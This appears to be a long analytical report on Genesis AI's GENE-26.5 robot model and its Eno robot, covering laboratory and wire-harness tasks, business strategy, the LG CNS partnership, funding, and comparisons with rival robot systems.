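But these machines depend on someone to prepare the deck. If a tube arrives in the wrong rack or with its cap still on, the machine usually can't handle it. Engineers can add a cap remover, a centrifuge with an automatic door and an arm that carries plates between them. This is worthwhile for a hospital laboratory that runs the same blood test thousands of times a day, but less so where procedures often change.

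A human-shaped hand is therefore probably best used for the work between the machines, such as opening tubes, loading centrifuges, fetching boxes of tips and pressing buttons designed for people. This makes the second half of the pipetting video more commercially interesting than the pipetting. A robot could load a liquid handler, leave the measuring to it and take the plate out afterwards. The robot would still need to be reliable, but its errors would be easier to see than 10 µl of missing liquid.

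### What the robot does with the cables

A wire harness is a bundle of cables and connectors that carries power and signals around a machine. A large car can have well over a thousand wires, totalling several kilometres. Genesis AI calls harnessing "a holy grail task in the automotive industry". In its video, the robot uses both hands to gather cables into a bundle, hang them on stands and wrap them in tape.

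This is only part of making a harness. The table shows how factories usually divide the work.

| Stage | How factories usually do it | In Genesis AI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and strip the wires, and attach metal terminals | Automatic machines | No |
| Lay the wires along a board with pegs and forks | By hand | Partly: the robot hangs cables on stands |
| Push the terminals into plastic connectors | Mostly by hand, with machines for some simpler harnesses | No |
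| Bundle and tape the branches | Mostly by hand, with some taping tools | Yes |
| Test the electrical connections | Automatic tester that a person connects | No |

In wire harnessing, the robot takes on work that factories have struggled to automate, partly because a cable's position is hard to describe. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid object such as a pipette. A metre of cable has no fixed shape, and even a crude model of it as 20 short straight pieces needs about 40 angles as well as a starting position. Cables also block one another from view, and a wire from a tight spool keeps some of its curl, so two wires of the same type and length can lie quite differently.

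Where the robot grips a wire also affects how far the free end sags. For small bends, the sag grows with the fourth power of the length beyond the grip. If 5 cm of wire sags by 1 mm, 10 cm of the same wire sags by 16 mm. If the robot grips the wire a few centimetres too far back, the end will be well below its expected position.

Tape sticks to fingers as readily as to cables. The robot has to keep it tight while passing the roll around the bundle, usually from one hand to the other. If the tape is 19 mm wide and each turn covers half of the last one, a 30 cm branch takes 32 turns. At 99% success per turn, the robot would tape the whole branch without a mistake only about 72% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because the robot could often unwind a bad turn and try again. Still, a few seconds of video can't show that a robot is consistent enough for taping.

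### Connectors and the cost of small errors

The demonstration's biggest omission is the connectors. Voss (2026), in *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning*, breaks down the related job of plugging in a cable, which takes a person about two seconds. The robot has to find the connector, grip it, line it up, detect resistance, correct the angle and notice the click when it is in. Pushing a terminal into a connector takes much the same steps, but the part is smaller and on the end of a floppy wire, and the gap around it may be only a fraction of a millimetre.

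A harness with 1,000 wires has about 2,000 ends. If the robot inserted each end correctly 99.9% of the time, about 14% of its harnesses would be free of errors. At 99.99%, about 82% would be. Electrical tests catch a wire in the wrong hole. But a terminal that touches its contact without locking can pass the test and come loose on the road, so workers listen for the click and then tug the wire.

In the Shanghai government's *Chinese startup Galbot accelerates humanoid robotics application* (2025), Galbot, a Chinese developer of humanoid robots, cited a similar range of 99.9% to 99.99%, apparently for the reliability that industrial work requires. Raising the success rate from 95%, the best that Zhou reported for cooking steps, to 99.9% means eliminating 49 of every 50 failures.

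### Why people still build harnesses

According to a summary in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Genesis AI*, 95% of industrial tasks are still done by hand because companies consider them impossible to automate. The summary gives no source for this figure, which covers all of industry. Harness assembly is a clear example of such work, though it remains manual for economic as well as technical reasons.

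Variety is one reason wire harnessing is hard to automate. A buyer who orders heated seats or a better sound system changes the wiring, so a factory may build thousands of versions of a harness for the same model of car. A worker can follow a new list of wires, while a special-purpose machine may need new fixtures. This favours a general-purpose robot if it can handle a new version without new training. Needing only an hour of robot data to learn a new type of task would be excellent, but an hour for each version of a harness would be far too much.

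The other reason is cheap labour. Suppliers have moved much of the work to lower-wage countries such as Mexico, Morocco and Romania. At an illustrative $5 an hour, a worker costs $10,000 a year, so a $32,000 pair of hands would cost more than three years of that worker's time, before the arms, cameras and maintenance. A robot that worked three shifts a day at 60% to 70% of human speed, Genesis AI's overall estimate for cooking, would recover the price of the hands in about 18 to 21 months. That could be attractive, but only if the hands last that long and nobody has to stand by to correct the robot's mistakes.

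Long supply chains are also vulnerable to disruption. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Volkswagen and BMW had to halt some production in Germany because harness factories in western Ukraine had stopped work. A car maker can't easily add the main harness later, since it runs under the carpets and behind the dashboard. Robots that made harnesses near the car plant would reduce this risk, even if they cost somewhat more than distant workers.

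Small harness orders may be an easier place to start than large ones for mass-produced cars. Customers of the American harness maker Senra Systems include aerospace and defence companies, which typically buy fewer harnesses than car makers and can pay more for each one. In a press release from the law firm O'Melveny, Senra's chief executive, Jordan Black, says of harnesses that companies of all sizes "still struggle to source and build them reliably", though this is partly a sales pitch.

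Car makers can also change the harness to suit the machines. Some are replacing one large harness with several shorter ones, each connected to a local computer in its part of the car. Shorter branches sag and tangle less, and simpler connectors are easier for ordinary machines to fill. If this continues, robots with hands may be left with only the tasks that are too awkward for ordinary machines.

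### Few signs of either job in customer trials

At the launch, Genesis AI was courting manufacturers in France, Germany and Italy, according to Particle.news. It released another wire-harness video in July. *Meet Eno* (Genesis AI, 2026) lists manufacturers, logistics companies and laboratories as the first customers for the company's robot. By November, Genesis AI was testing a few units with customers, including the South Korean company LG CNS, for industrial and logistics applications, according to *Genesis AI* (Colinmaire, 2026). Those applications could include wire harnessing, but the report doesn't mention it, and none of the customers it names is a laboratory.

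The company has not published customers' cycle times or failure rates for either task. Voss also notes the lack of independent validation of how well the company's robots transfer skills to new tasks.

AgiBot, a Chinese rival, has tested its robots more publicly on a simpler job. Four of them completed an eight-hour live-streamed shift at a tablet factory in Nanchang, handling tablets for final inspection, according to Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026). AgiBot's team found and fixed about 60 problems during factory testing, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*. Some robots collided because they misread their sensors, and others lost commands because two communication systems didn't match. The company still considers matching human pace at very high reliability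 an unsolved problem, even with tablets, which are rigid and all the same shape.

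## Selling the model and building the Eno robot

Genesis AI could earn money from GENE-26.5 by supplying it to companies that already make industrial robots, or by building its own robot around it. In July 2025, the company said it was building a "universal robotics foundation model" and a "horizontal robotics platform". A horizontal platform serves many industries, and a universal model would presumably run on many makers' robots, but neither description commits the company to selling the model without a robot.

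By June 2026, Genesis AI had shifted its emphasis to hardware. Its *Partnering with LG CNS to Scale General-Purpose Robotics Across Enterprise Operations* (2026) describes an "AI plus hardware universal platform", which uses the company's own hardware. Genesis AI does not appear to have announced any robot maker that uses GENE under licence.

### What supplying the model would involve

If Genesis AI licensed GENE to a robot maker and kept the weights on its own servers, the maker couldn't copy them, but its robots would depend on a network connection. A 50 ms round trip would be more than five times as long as the 9 ms delay Genesis AI achieved in its arms, and losing the connection while pouring a drink would be worse. Most factories would probably want the model on a computer inside the robot, so Genesis AI would have to hand over the weights, perhaps in encrypted form.

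The maker would then have to fit the model to a different body. A robot with two seven-joint arms and two 20-joint hands needs 54 targets at each step, while one with two six-joint arms and simple grippers needs only 14. Deleting the other 40 isn't enough, because the glove recordings show people rolling a cap between finger and thumb, which a gripper cannot do. It has to turn the cap by rotating the wrist, a movement that few people in the recordings would have made. The less a robot's hand resembles a human one, the less useful the glove data is and the more new robot data it needs.

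The maker might also have to give up its own control software. Genesis AI replaced its arm supplier's controller, which lagged by about 80 ms, and another maker's arms could have a similar lag.

Adapting the model costs roughly the same whether the robot maker sells ten robots or ten thousand. To use invented figures, if the engineering cost $500,000 and each robot brought in $5,000 a year in licence fees, 100 robots would cover the cost in a year, but ten would take a decade. A model supplier would therefore prefer a few large robot makers to many small ones.

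Each new job also needs fine-tuning, and recording the data for it probably costs less than testing the result. If an hour of robot data takes three hours to record, it costs $75 in wages at $25 an hour. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, engineers need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure, which takes five hours at one attempt a minute. They have to start again whenever they change the model to fix a fault.

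If Genesis AI pays for the recordings, it has a strong reason to make the model need less data, but it could lose money on a customer with many small jobs. If the customer pays, a factory that changes products every month may decide that the robot isn't worth it. Genesis AI would also want to train future models on the recordings, whereas a manufacturer might not want its methods to help a competitor's robots.

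The company expects these costs to fall because, it says, GENE needs less data and time for each new task than for the last. If each task took 10% less data than the one before, and the first took 60 minutes of data, the tenth would take about 23. The claim can't be true of every task, because threading a needle after learning to move boxes would surely take more data, not less. Genesis AI's fine-tuning tests support a related but different claim, that models pre-trained on more data need less task data.

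### One system or a part for sale?

When Zhou introduced the company's own robot, he told The Robot Report that the "only path" to a really useful robot was "a single, comprehensive system". If he is right, GENE would be an inferior product on another maker's robot. Genesis AI acts as if it believes this. According to Marchandon and Sterling, it designs its own actuators, motors, gearboxes and hands, though it buys its computing chips from Nvidia.

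The May videos are good evidence against a strict version of Zhou's argument. According to the company's technical blog post, the model was not yet running on the new Genesis hand, and the arms' original controller came from an outside supplier. The robot still cracked eggs and solved a Rubik's cube, so the model can do impressive things without the hand Genesis AI designed for it. However, the hand in the videos also had five fingers, and the company had replaced the arms' control software. The videos suggest that GENE can move to a similar body, but they don't show how well it would work with a two-jaw gripper.

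As a compromise, Genesis AI could sell the hand and the model together for other makers to use with their own robot arms. This would keep the hand matched to the glove, where the company's argument for designing components together is strongest. Genesis AI has not announced such a package and says it is developing more robot bodies itself.

Building its own robots also makes Genesis AI a competitor of the companies it might supply. A robot maker would have to buy its most important component from a rival, and perhaps share recordings of every failure with that rival. Some makers would accept this if GENE were clearly the best model available, but GENE would be hard to sell while nobody outside the company can measure how good it is.

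### A robot without a head

Genesis AI unveiled its own robot, Eno, on 16 June 2026, six weeks after GENE-26.5. Eno has two arms with human-like hands and a body of three hinged panels, which Marchandon and Sterling compare to oversized playing cards. The panels stand on a rotating, wheeled base. They unfold to raise the arms to about human height and fold down to the volume of a checked suitcase, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The anti-humanoid*.

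The robot has no head, partly as a matter of taste. Daniel Hundt, who leads design, asked what kind of robot people would be comfortable meeting in their home at two in the morning, and concluded that it should look more like good furniture than a person. Zhou says a robot doesn't need a head because its brain is on a chip. But a head can also hold cameras high up and show people nearby where the robot is looking.

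An optional screen could do the second of these jobs. Genesis AI says the screen will show Eno's intended actions, reasoning and operating state. Seeing a planned movement helps someone standing next to the robot, and they can check it a second later by watching the arm. Reasoning is harder to check, because a neural network can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its action.

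Genesis AI also says its model lets Eno work from a general goal, remember what has happened, adapt to changes and manage whole workflows, such as keeping a production line stocked. In the May videos, the longest single task was a four-minute recipe, and a separate program planned the moves for the Rubik's cube. Keeping a line stocked for eight hours would be a very different achievement, and the company's announcement contains no success rates for it.

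### Wheels or legs

Most well-known robots with two arms and human-like hands also have two legs. Zhou told Fast Company Middle East that Genesis AI's founders at first discussed building a legged robot, but that many potential customers asked for wheels because they use less energy. Vivian Sun told Reuters that most industrial customers have flat floors and that legs would make sense only for uses such as climbing stairs (Marchandon and Lo Nostro).

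Rolling can take much less energy than walking. If rolling resistance is 2% of an 80 kg robot's weight, pushing it a kilometre across a smooth floor takes about 4.4 watt-hours, before losses in the motors. A walking robot of the same weight needs about 218 watt-hours if each metre takes as much energy as lifting itself one metre. The saving is worth only a few cents of electricity, but it lets the robot work longer on a battery. A manipulation robot also spends most of its day at a bench, where a wheeled base needs no power to stay upright but a humanoid has to keep its balance.

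Wheels are also safer in an emergency stop, which can cut power to the motors and leave the robot's base standing still. A humanoid that loses power falls over and could land on someone nearby. Legs also add parts that can fail, usually ten to twelve motors per pair. Popa describes Eno as a cheaper and more practical alternative to humanoids. The design makes this plausible, but comparing costs would require a price.

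One argument for legs over wheels is that floors are less flat than they look. Slowly pushing a wheel 15 cm in diameter over a 2 cm door sill takes a horizontal force equal to about 93% of the weight on that wheel. Larger wheels make this easier but take up more space. A tall robot on a narrow base can also tip over. If Eno weighed 80 kg and its wheels were 25 cm from its centre, a steady push of about 163 N at a height of 1.2 m would tip it. A humanoid could take a step to catch itself. Folding down before travelling would help Eno by lowering its centre of gravity.

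Genesis AI's own reasoning is also an argument for a humanoid body. The company says human data transfers best to a hand shaped like a human one. The same should be true of the body, because people don't work with their hands alone. Someone lifting a crate bends their knees, leans back and shifts a foot. A humanoid could copy the whole movement, while Eno has to do the same job with folding panels and wheels.

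This is a fair objection for heavy or awkward jobs, but it matters much less for assembling small parts at a bench, where workers use their legs mainly to stand. Eno's upper body also follows human proportions so that its arms can move like a person's. Wheels look like the better choice for the factories and laboratories that Genesis AI wants to serve first. Legs would be most useful in homes and outdoor work, which come last on its list.

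eWeek's *Genesis AI’s Eno Robot Tests Whether Enterprise Bots Need Legs* (2026) makes a similar assessment of the trade-off, but points out that a sensible base doesn't prove the robot can work through a full shift. It also isn't obvious that the first jobs need Eno's hands. A photograph published at the launch shows it moving boxes in a warehouse in Sunnyvale, California, which a much simpler gripper can do.

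### The partnership with LG CNS

Genesis AI announced its first large partner, LG CNS, on the same day as Eno. LG CNS is the IT services company of the South Korean LG group and works as a system integrator, which means it installs technology from different suppliers and connects it to a customer's existing operations. In a warehouse, for example, an integrator would link the robot to the software that tracks orders, decide where people may walk and train staff to deal with a stuck robot.

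The partnership has three phases:

1. The two companies look through the operations of LG affiliates and other LG CNS customers for jobs that suit Eno.
2. They run a pilot and write a joint procedure for documenting the work, collecting data, training the model further and testing it.
3. They deploy robots more widely, in LG companies first and then with other customers.

The work begins at LG sites in the United States. In *LG CNS to Develop Commercial Model for General-Purpose Robots with Genesis AI*, Shin (2026) reports that LG CNS's chief technology officer, Park Sang-yeop, described the company's role as finding innovative technologies and helping to apply them at scale. Neither company, in its account of the agreement, mentions an order for a specific number of robots or says who pays for the data collection and training.

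LG CNS could be very useful to Genesis AI as an integrator because it already knows many of the factories and the people who run them. Without an integrator, the startup would have to send its own engineers to every factory. But the partnership isn't exclusive on LG's side, and other parts of the group are building their own robots. 박 (2026) reported in *LG·엔비디아 휴머노이드 내년 1분기 출격…美공장에 투입*, on the Korean news site iNews24, that LG Electronics planned to put its wheeled robot, CLOiD, on a washing-machine line in Tennessee before the end of 2026. Nam (2026) reported in August, in *LG to unveil Nvidia-powered humanoid robot in Q1 next year*, that the group also plans to unveil a humanoid based on Nvidia's robot model, GR00T, in the first quarter of 2027.

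LG CNS is building GR00T into its platform for industrial robots, according to NVIDIA. Eno therefore has to compete for work inside the group that is testing it. This makes the pilot a tougher test than a trial with a customer that has no alternative, so a large order from LG afterwards would be good evidence that Eno is useful.

### Ten robots or dozens?

Accounts differ on how many robots Genesis AI had built by June. Sun told Reuters that the company had already made "dozens of units" and would increase production in the second half of the year. Zhou told Fast Company Middle East that the first production batch was about ten. Both could be right if Sun was including prototypes. Value The Markets' *Genesis AI Introduces Eno, a General-Purpose Robot for Industrial Use*, a weaker source, describes dozens of robots as the target for an initial pilot run by the end of 2026.

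All of these numbers are small. Fast Company Middle East contrasts Genesis AI's plans with those of Chinese humanoid makers, which were deploying thousands of robots. But a few dozen robots are enough to find out what breaks. If 30 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would run for 60,000 hours in total, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours would appear about 60 times. It would cost less to find and fix such a fault before building thousands of robots.

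Zhou said in June that he was in no hurry to build very large numbers of robots, and expected about a year and a half of development before serious large-scale deployment, which would be around the end of 2027. In November he told Reuters that Genesis AI was testing a small number of robots with customers and expected a wider rollout in 2027. The two timetables are compatible only if that rollout stays modest for most of the year.

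The company built the first batch in China. Zhou planned to move assembly elsewhere later in 2026. He thought an American assembly line was feasible fairly soon, but expected the supply chain to take longer to move because China dominates it. In November, the company was still only planning to use an American supply chain and contract manufacturers.

### From Europe to the United States

At the May launch, Genesis AI was talking to manufacturers in France, Germany and Italy, according to Particle.news. By November, Zhou was prioritizing the United States, with a broader expansion in Europe to follow. The June agreement with LG CNS had already put American sites first.

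Convenience is a more likely reason for the switch than high American wages, because German factory workers are expensive too. Genesis AI's engineers in San Carlos can visit a nearby warehouse the day a robot fails, and LG's American operations give the company several possible test sites through one partner. European manufacturers may get a more reliable robot by waiting, though Genesis AI will learn mostly from American workplaces in the first trials.

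### The $500 million round

Genesis AI announced its Series A, usually a startup's first large funding round after the seed stage, on 17 November 2026. It raised $500 million, nearly five times as much as in its seed round. The company was valued at $3.5 billion including the new money, or $3 billion without it, according to EconoTimes' *Genesis AI Raises $500 Million to Expand Its Robot Business* (2026). If all the money bought new shares, the new investors received about a seventh of the company.

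In July, *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m* (Dina, 2026) had reported a valuation of $3 billion. If this figure excluded the new money, the price hardly changed during the negotiations.

Khosla Ventures, Eclipse and Premji Invest led the round together. The other investors fall into roughly three groups:

- Financial and public investors included Bpifrance, HSG and Durable Capital.
- Technology companies invested through their venture arms: Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Ericsson.
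- Individual investors included Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel and Zach Kirkhorn, a former chief financial officer of Tesla.

A round of this size shows that experienced investors think the company could become very valuable, and they may have seen test results that the public hasn't. It is weaker evidence that the robot already works well. Khosla and Eclipse led the seed round, so they already had a stake in the company when they helped set its new price. Premji Invest's decision to co-lead this round is more informative because the firm does not appear among the earlier backers.

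The technology companies have additional reasons to invest. Nvidia sells chips to Genesis AI and gains from the growth of robotics whichever robot succeeds. It also supplies the model behind LG's planned humanoid, so it has an interest in both competing robots. Samsung, LG's main domestic rival, has put money into a robot that LG is helping to commercialise. On 26 November, *삼성이 투자하고 LG가 키운다…피지컬 AI 유망주에 동반 러브콜* (서, 2026) described the two groups as courting the same startup.

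Zhou told Reuters that the money would pay for making more Eno robots, collecting more data, training the model and improving the robot's handling of objects. Genesis AI announced, according to Dina, that deployment would start in factories and warehouses. In June, laboratories had been among the first planned customers, and Fast Company Middle East had reported that Eno would go to them first. The company may still intend to serve laboratories, but factories and warehouses have many more jobs that are alike, and dropping a box usually costs less than spoiling a laboratory sample.

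### The end-of-2026 target

In June, Genesis AI planned to begin production and "targeted customer deployments" by the end of 2026. The November trials arguably meet this target, because a few robots working at selected customers' sites could count as a targeted deployment. They would not count if deployment means that customers have bought the robots and rely on them for daily work. Reuters described the arrangements as tests and did not mention payment.

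eWeek listed five things that buyers still needed from the company in June: named customers, a price, the load the robot can carry, safety validation and evidence that it can work a full shift. Genesis AI had already named LG CNS as a partner, and a provisional load of 3 to 5 kg per arm has since appeared in the press. It does not appear to have published a price, the results of safety tests or a figure for working time between failures.

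It is also unclear which version of the model the customers are testing, because the company calls it GENE, without a number, in its June announcements. Eno may run a newer model or a version of GENE-26.5 with further training, so success at an LG factory wouldn't necessarily show how good the May release was.

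## How GENE-26.5 compares with rival robot systems

In its May press release, Genesis AI called the filmed tasks "the most complex tasks ever performed by robots". It didn't say how it measures complexity, and whether the claim is true depends on the measure.

The longest task for which Genesis AI gives a time is a four-minute recipe. Two months earlier, the San Francisco startup Physical Intelligence had announced a memory system for tasks lasting more than ten minutes. The dish wasn't new for robots either, as Epoch AI's February review had already mentioned one making an omelette.

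The claim is stronger if complexity means what the fingers have to do. Most rivals were using two-jaw grippers, which can't crack an egg one-handed or flip a straw. One possible exception is Tars, a Chinese company that had reportedly shown a robot doing embroidery. Epoch AI advises scepticism because the only evidence is Tars's commercial videos, but the main evidence for GENE-26.5 is also company video. A fair version of the claim is that Genesis AI had probably filmed the widest range of five-fingered skills from a single model by May 2026.

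### What four rivals have published

Among rival systems, Generalist's GEN-1 uses the method most similar to GENE-26.5's. It was released in April, a month before GENE-26.5. Generalist pre-trains the model on recordings of people wearing cheap devices, then adapts it with about an hour of robot data per task. According to Ars Technica, the devices are pincers, so the wearers work with something like a gripper.

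Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model succeeds 99% of the time at packing phones, folding boxes and servicing robot vacuums, compared with 62%, 81% and 50% for its previous model, GEN-0. GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row "without intervention". At a 99% success rate, the chance of 1,800 straight successes would be about one in 70 million, so either the rate for blocks was much higher or the robot corrected its own mistakes. These tasks are easier than cracking eggs, but GEN-1 also needed only an hour of robot data per skill, as Genesis AI's model did.

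Physical Intelligence's model, π0.7, also came out in April, and its main strength is handling tasks it hasn't trained on. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. They report success rates often above 90% for familiar tasks, and 60% to 80% for new tasks or familiar tasks on a new robot. The model folded shirts 80% of the time on a pair of large industrial arms, though none of its laundry training data came from them. Ten expert human operators, also folding shirts with that robot for the first time, managed 80.6%.

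Asking the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer was not enough. A person first had to talk it through the steps, and the team then trained a second model to give those instructions.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls both five-fingered hands and grippers. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, reports success rates of 92% on a light-bulb task, 44% on tying a rubbish bag and 40% on sealing a ziplock bag, which the robot did with a hand. With a gripper, it reached 89.6% on precise insertion, according to *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI. The post also quotes DeepMind acknowledging that multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging". The tasks differ, so these results don't prove that grippers are better. But they make GENE-26.5's 50% to 60% on its hardest cooking steps look less weak, since Google's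 system also fails about half the time on delicate finger work.

Genesis AI is no longer alone in claiming human-level dexterity. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) still described it as a goal. DeepMind launched the next version on 10 November, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity" with a 22-degree-of-freedom hand.

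Figure's humanoid performs the least varied task, but its footage is some of the most convincing. Epoch AI reports that an uncut video shows it sorting parcels for an hour at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%.

The table uses the companies' own numbers, with Figure's taken from Epoch AI's review. "Not given" means the announcement or review doesn't include the number.

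| | GENE-26.5 | GEN-1 | π0.7 | Gemini Robotics 2 | Figure's humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or gripper | Five-fingered hands | Pincer-like grippers | Two-jaw grippers | Five-fingered hands and two-jaw grippers | Humanoid hands |
| Main data source | People, through gloves and video | People, through wearable pincers | Robots, plus human video and web data | Not given | Not given |
| Hours of data | Over 200,000 | Over 500,000 | No total in the main paper | Not given | Not given |
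| Typical tasks | Cooking, pipetting, taping cables | Folding boxes, packing phones | Laundry, making espresso, peeling vegetables | Tying and sealing bags, insertion | Sorting parcels |
| Success rate | 90–95% for most cooking steps, 50–60% for the hardest | 99% on three tasks | Often over 90% on familiar tasks | 40% and 44% on two bag tasks, 89.6% on insertion | About 95% |
| Speed | 60–70% of a person's | 12.1 seconds to fold a box | Similar to or faster than the company's specialist models | Not given | About a quarter of a worker's |
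| New places and objects | Better with more data in simulation, no rates given | No rates given | 60–80% on new tasks, six unseen rooms | No rates given | Not shown |

### Why the figures don't give a ranking

The companies count success differently. GEN-1's success rate is counted per whole box, while Zhou's rates for GENE-26.5 are for single steps of a recipe. In the unseen kitchens and bedrooms, where each job had three to six instructions, Ai and colleagues measured the share of instructions the robot followed correctly. If mistakes are independent, a robot that follows 90% of instructions correctly would finish a six-instruction job without a mistake 53% of the time.

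Speed has no common baseline either. Generalist compares GEN-1 with earlier robots, and times each box only from when the robot touches it to start folding until the fold is complete. On that basis, GEN-1 would produce about 295 good boxes per hour of folding, compared with 86 for GEN-0. These figures don't show how GEN-1 compares with a human packer, whose work also includes fetching the cardboard.

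The choice of tasks may matter most when comparing success rates. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach a 99% success rate. Genesis AI deliberately filmed difficult methods, such as cracking an egg with one hand. Ranking the models by success rate would therefore favor the company that picked the easiest tasks.

The companies' hours of data are not comparable either. Generalist's pincers record contact with objects in a form close to what a gripper needs, while Genesis AI's total combines glove data with video in unknown proportions. Generalist probably has far more data from wearable devices, but that data lacks much of what Genesis AI's gloves record, such as how the fingers share a load.

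GEN-1 is a reasonable first choice for folding boxes, and π0.7 for a robot that has to work in many different rooms. GENE-26.5 looks most attractive for jobs that need fingers, but there is much less evidence of reliability on those jobs.

### Epoch AI's review of where autonomy works

Yann Rivière and Jean-Stanislas Denain wrote Epoch AI's review three months before the GENE-26.5 launch. They chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, looked for the best robot at each one regardless of its shape, and assigned the task to one of five stages. They rated the manipulation tasks as follows:

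| Stage | Industrial tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | None |
| Pilot deployment | None | None |
| Validated in lab | Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects | Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out rubbish |
| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals |

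Picking and placing works commercially because a warehouse can arrange its shelves and conveyors around the robot. Epoch AI cites Amazon's Vulcan, which handles items as different as books and bags of sweets, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes. Interviews with roboticists suggested that such robots succeed more than 99% of the time.

DYNA Robotics provided the strongest evidence in laundry. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. The company also reports folding over 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success, at about 60% of human speed. At one napkin every 102 seconds, this implies that a person would need about a minute per napkin, which seems far too slow unless the fold was elaborate.

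Epoch AI considers transfer to new objects, places and tasks a bigger obstacle than speed, since a robot working at 40% of a person's speed can do an eight-hour day's work in 20 hours. Few companies demonstrate such transfer, and even fewer measure it.

Epoch AI noted that people had peeled and cut the ingredients for Zippy, a cooking robot, whereas Genesis AI's robot cut its own tomato. But Epoch AI's definition of cooking also requires a robot to learn a similar recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, while Genesis AI allows for up to 200 recordings of a single short skill. The omelette might move cooking up one stage at most, to "significant limits in lab".

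On wire harnessing, the review compares Genesis AI with the Chinese battery maker CATL, which has deployed humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, with a claimed reliability of 99% at human speed. Genesis AI's harness video leaves out connectors. CATL's robots do a much narrower job, but it is arguably the more valuable part, and they do it in a factory.

Epoch AI's task list doesn't include pipetting. The closest task is inserting small objects, which must be ones the robot hasn't seen in training. A comparable pipetting test would use an unfamiliar brand of pipette and a different centrifuge.

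The review's method is somewhat unfair to Genesis AI. It chooses the best robot for each task, so it doesn't account for GENE-26.5's main strength, which is that one model can do many tasks. That may not matter to a customer with one job, but it matters to a small laboratory that has 20 jobs and can't buy a separate machine for each.

Epoch AI also says better dexterity might not transform manufacturing, because factories have already divided most work between specialized machines and people whose work is mainly thinking. Wire harnessing is a good counterexample, since thousands of people still do it by hand. Smaller factories that can't afford custom machinery may have many more such tasks.

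### Human data or robot data?

Genesis AI and Generalist both expect recordings of people to provide most of what a robot needs to learn, but Generalist has the better evidence so far. On the three tasks with published rates, a version of GEN-0 averaged 19% without pre-training and 64% with pre-training on human recordings. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes earlier tests in which different people recorded the pre-training and task data in different environments. More pre-training still helped, so the model wasn't just memorising a familiar room.

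Generalist also argues that teleoperation teaches robots to be slow, whereas recordings of people working directly contain movements at natural speed.

GEN-1's success is good evidence for using human data, but it isn't evidence for Genesis AI's choice of a five-fingered hand. Generalist made human hands work more like a gripper, whereas Genesis AI is making a robot hand more like a human one.

The best argument for robot data is that, unlike recordings of people, it shows a robot's own mistakes, such as a slipping gripper, and which recoveries work. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on attempts by earlier models, including failures, and labelled the training episodes for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, speed and mistakes. When the robot works, the software sets these labels to quality 5 and no mistakes. Leaving out the earlier models' attempts made π0.7 worse on all the tasks in that comparison,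 especially in successes per hour.

Quality labels matter for human data too. In a laundry experiment, adding lower-quality recordings improved the model when the recordings were labeled but could make it worse when they weren't. Recordings of factory workers wearing sensor gloves will also include clumsy moments, and Genesis AI doesn't mention quality labels in its launch documents.

Robot data can also carry over between robots better than one would expect from Genesis AI's argument. Most of π0.7's folding data came from small, light arms, whose operators often tilted the gripper to pick up a shirt. The model had no demonstrations of folding with the large industrial arms, but when it controlled them, it gripped from straight above, which suited those arms better.

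A related disagreement is whether robots need touch sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots impressed Holson without any force sensing, but they averaged about 52% across his challenge tasks, according to Epoch AI, and took about five times as long as a person to use a key. Touch sensing could still help robots do such tasks quickly and reliably.

All three companies mix their data. Physical Intelligence trains on video from people's head-mounted cameras, while Genesis AI and Generalist fine-tune on robot recordings. Generalist also used reinforcement learning, so human data alone doesn't explain GEN-1's 99%. Robots will most likely learn their range of skills from human recordings and gain the last few percentage points of reliability from their own practice. If so, Genesis AI will need many more robot hours than its launch figures suggest, at least for jobs that need more than 95% reliability.

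### The whole machine or only the model?

Physical Intelligence (2026) uses a comparison with software to argue for supplying only the robot model. A developer whose app needs to understand language pays to use an existing language model instead of training one. Similarly, a company that knows hospital laundries could concentrate on hospitals and pay to use an existing robot model.

The company opened a test version of such a service in October. Customers upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model and run it from the cloud on their own robots. Other model makers also rely on outside hardware. DeepMind used robots from Apptronik and Franka, and Generalist used arms from Elite Robots (2026), a Chinese manufacturer.

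π0.7's design reduces the problem of delay when a robot is run from the cloud. The model plans 50 steps at a time, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new plan, so it can keep moving while it waits for the next one. In training, the team simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Such delays are fine for folding a shirt, but catching an egg as it slips through a robot's fingers needs a faster response, which would have to come from software on the robot. DeepMind offers a smaller model that runs entirely on the robot, and says the model can adapt to a new two-armed body with typically fewer than 200 examples.

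Gervet argues that building everything lets Genesis AI solve a problem wherever it arises, because the company is "controlling every layer". If a robot drops a cap, the fault could lie in the finger, the motor controller, the camera or the model. A company that supplies only the model can fix only the model. The comparison with language models also fails here, because two robot hands can respond to the same command with different forces, whereas text is the same on every computer.

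Experience in warehouses partly supports this. Vulcan and Stretch, the deployed robots in Epoch AI's review, are purpose-built. But they are also specialized, so their success is weak evidence of whether one company can build a good general-purpose robot.

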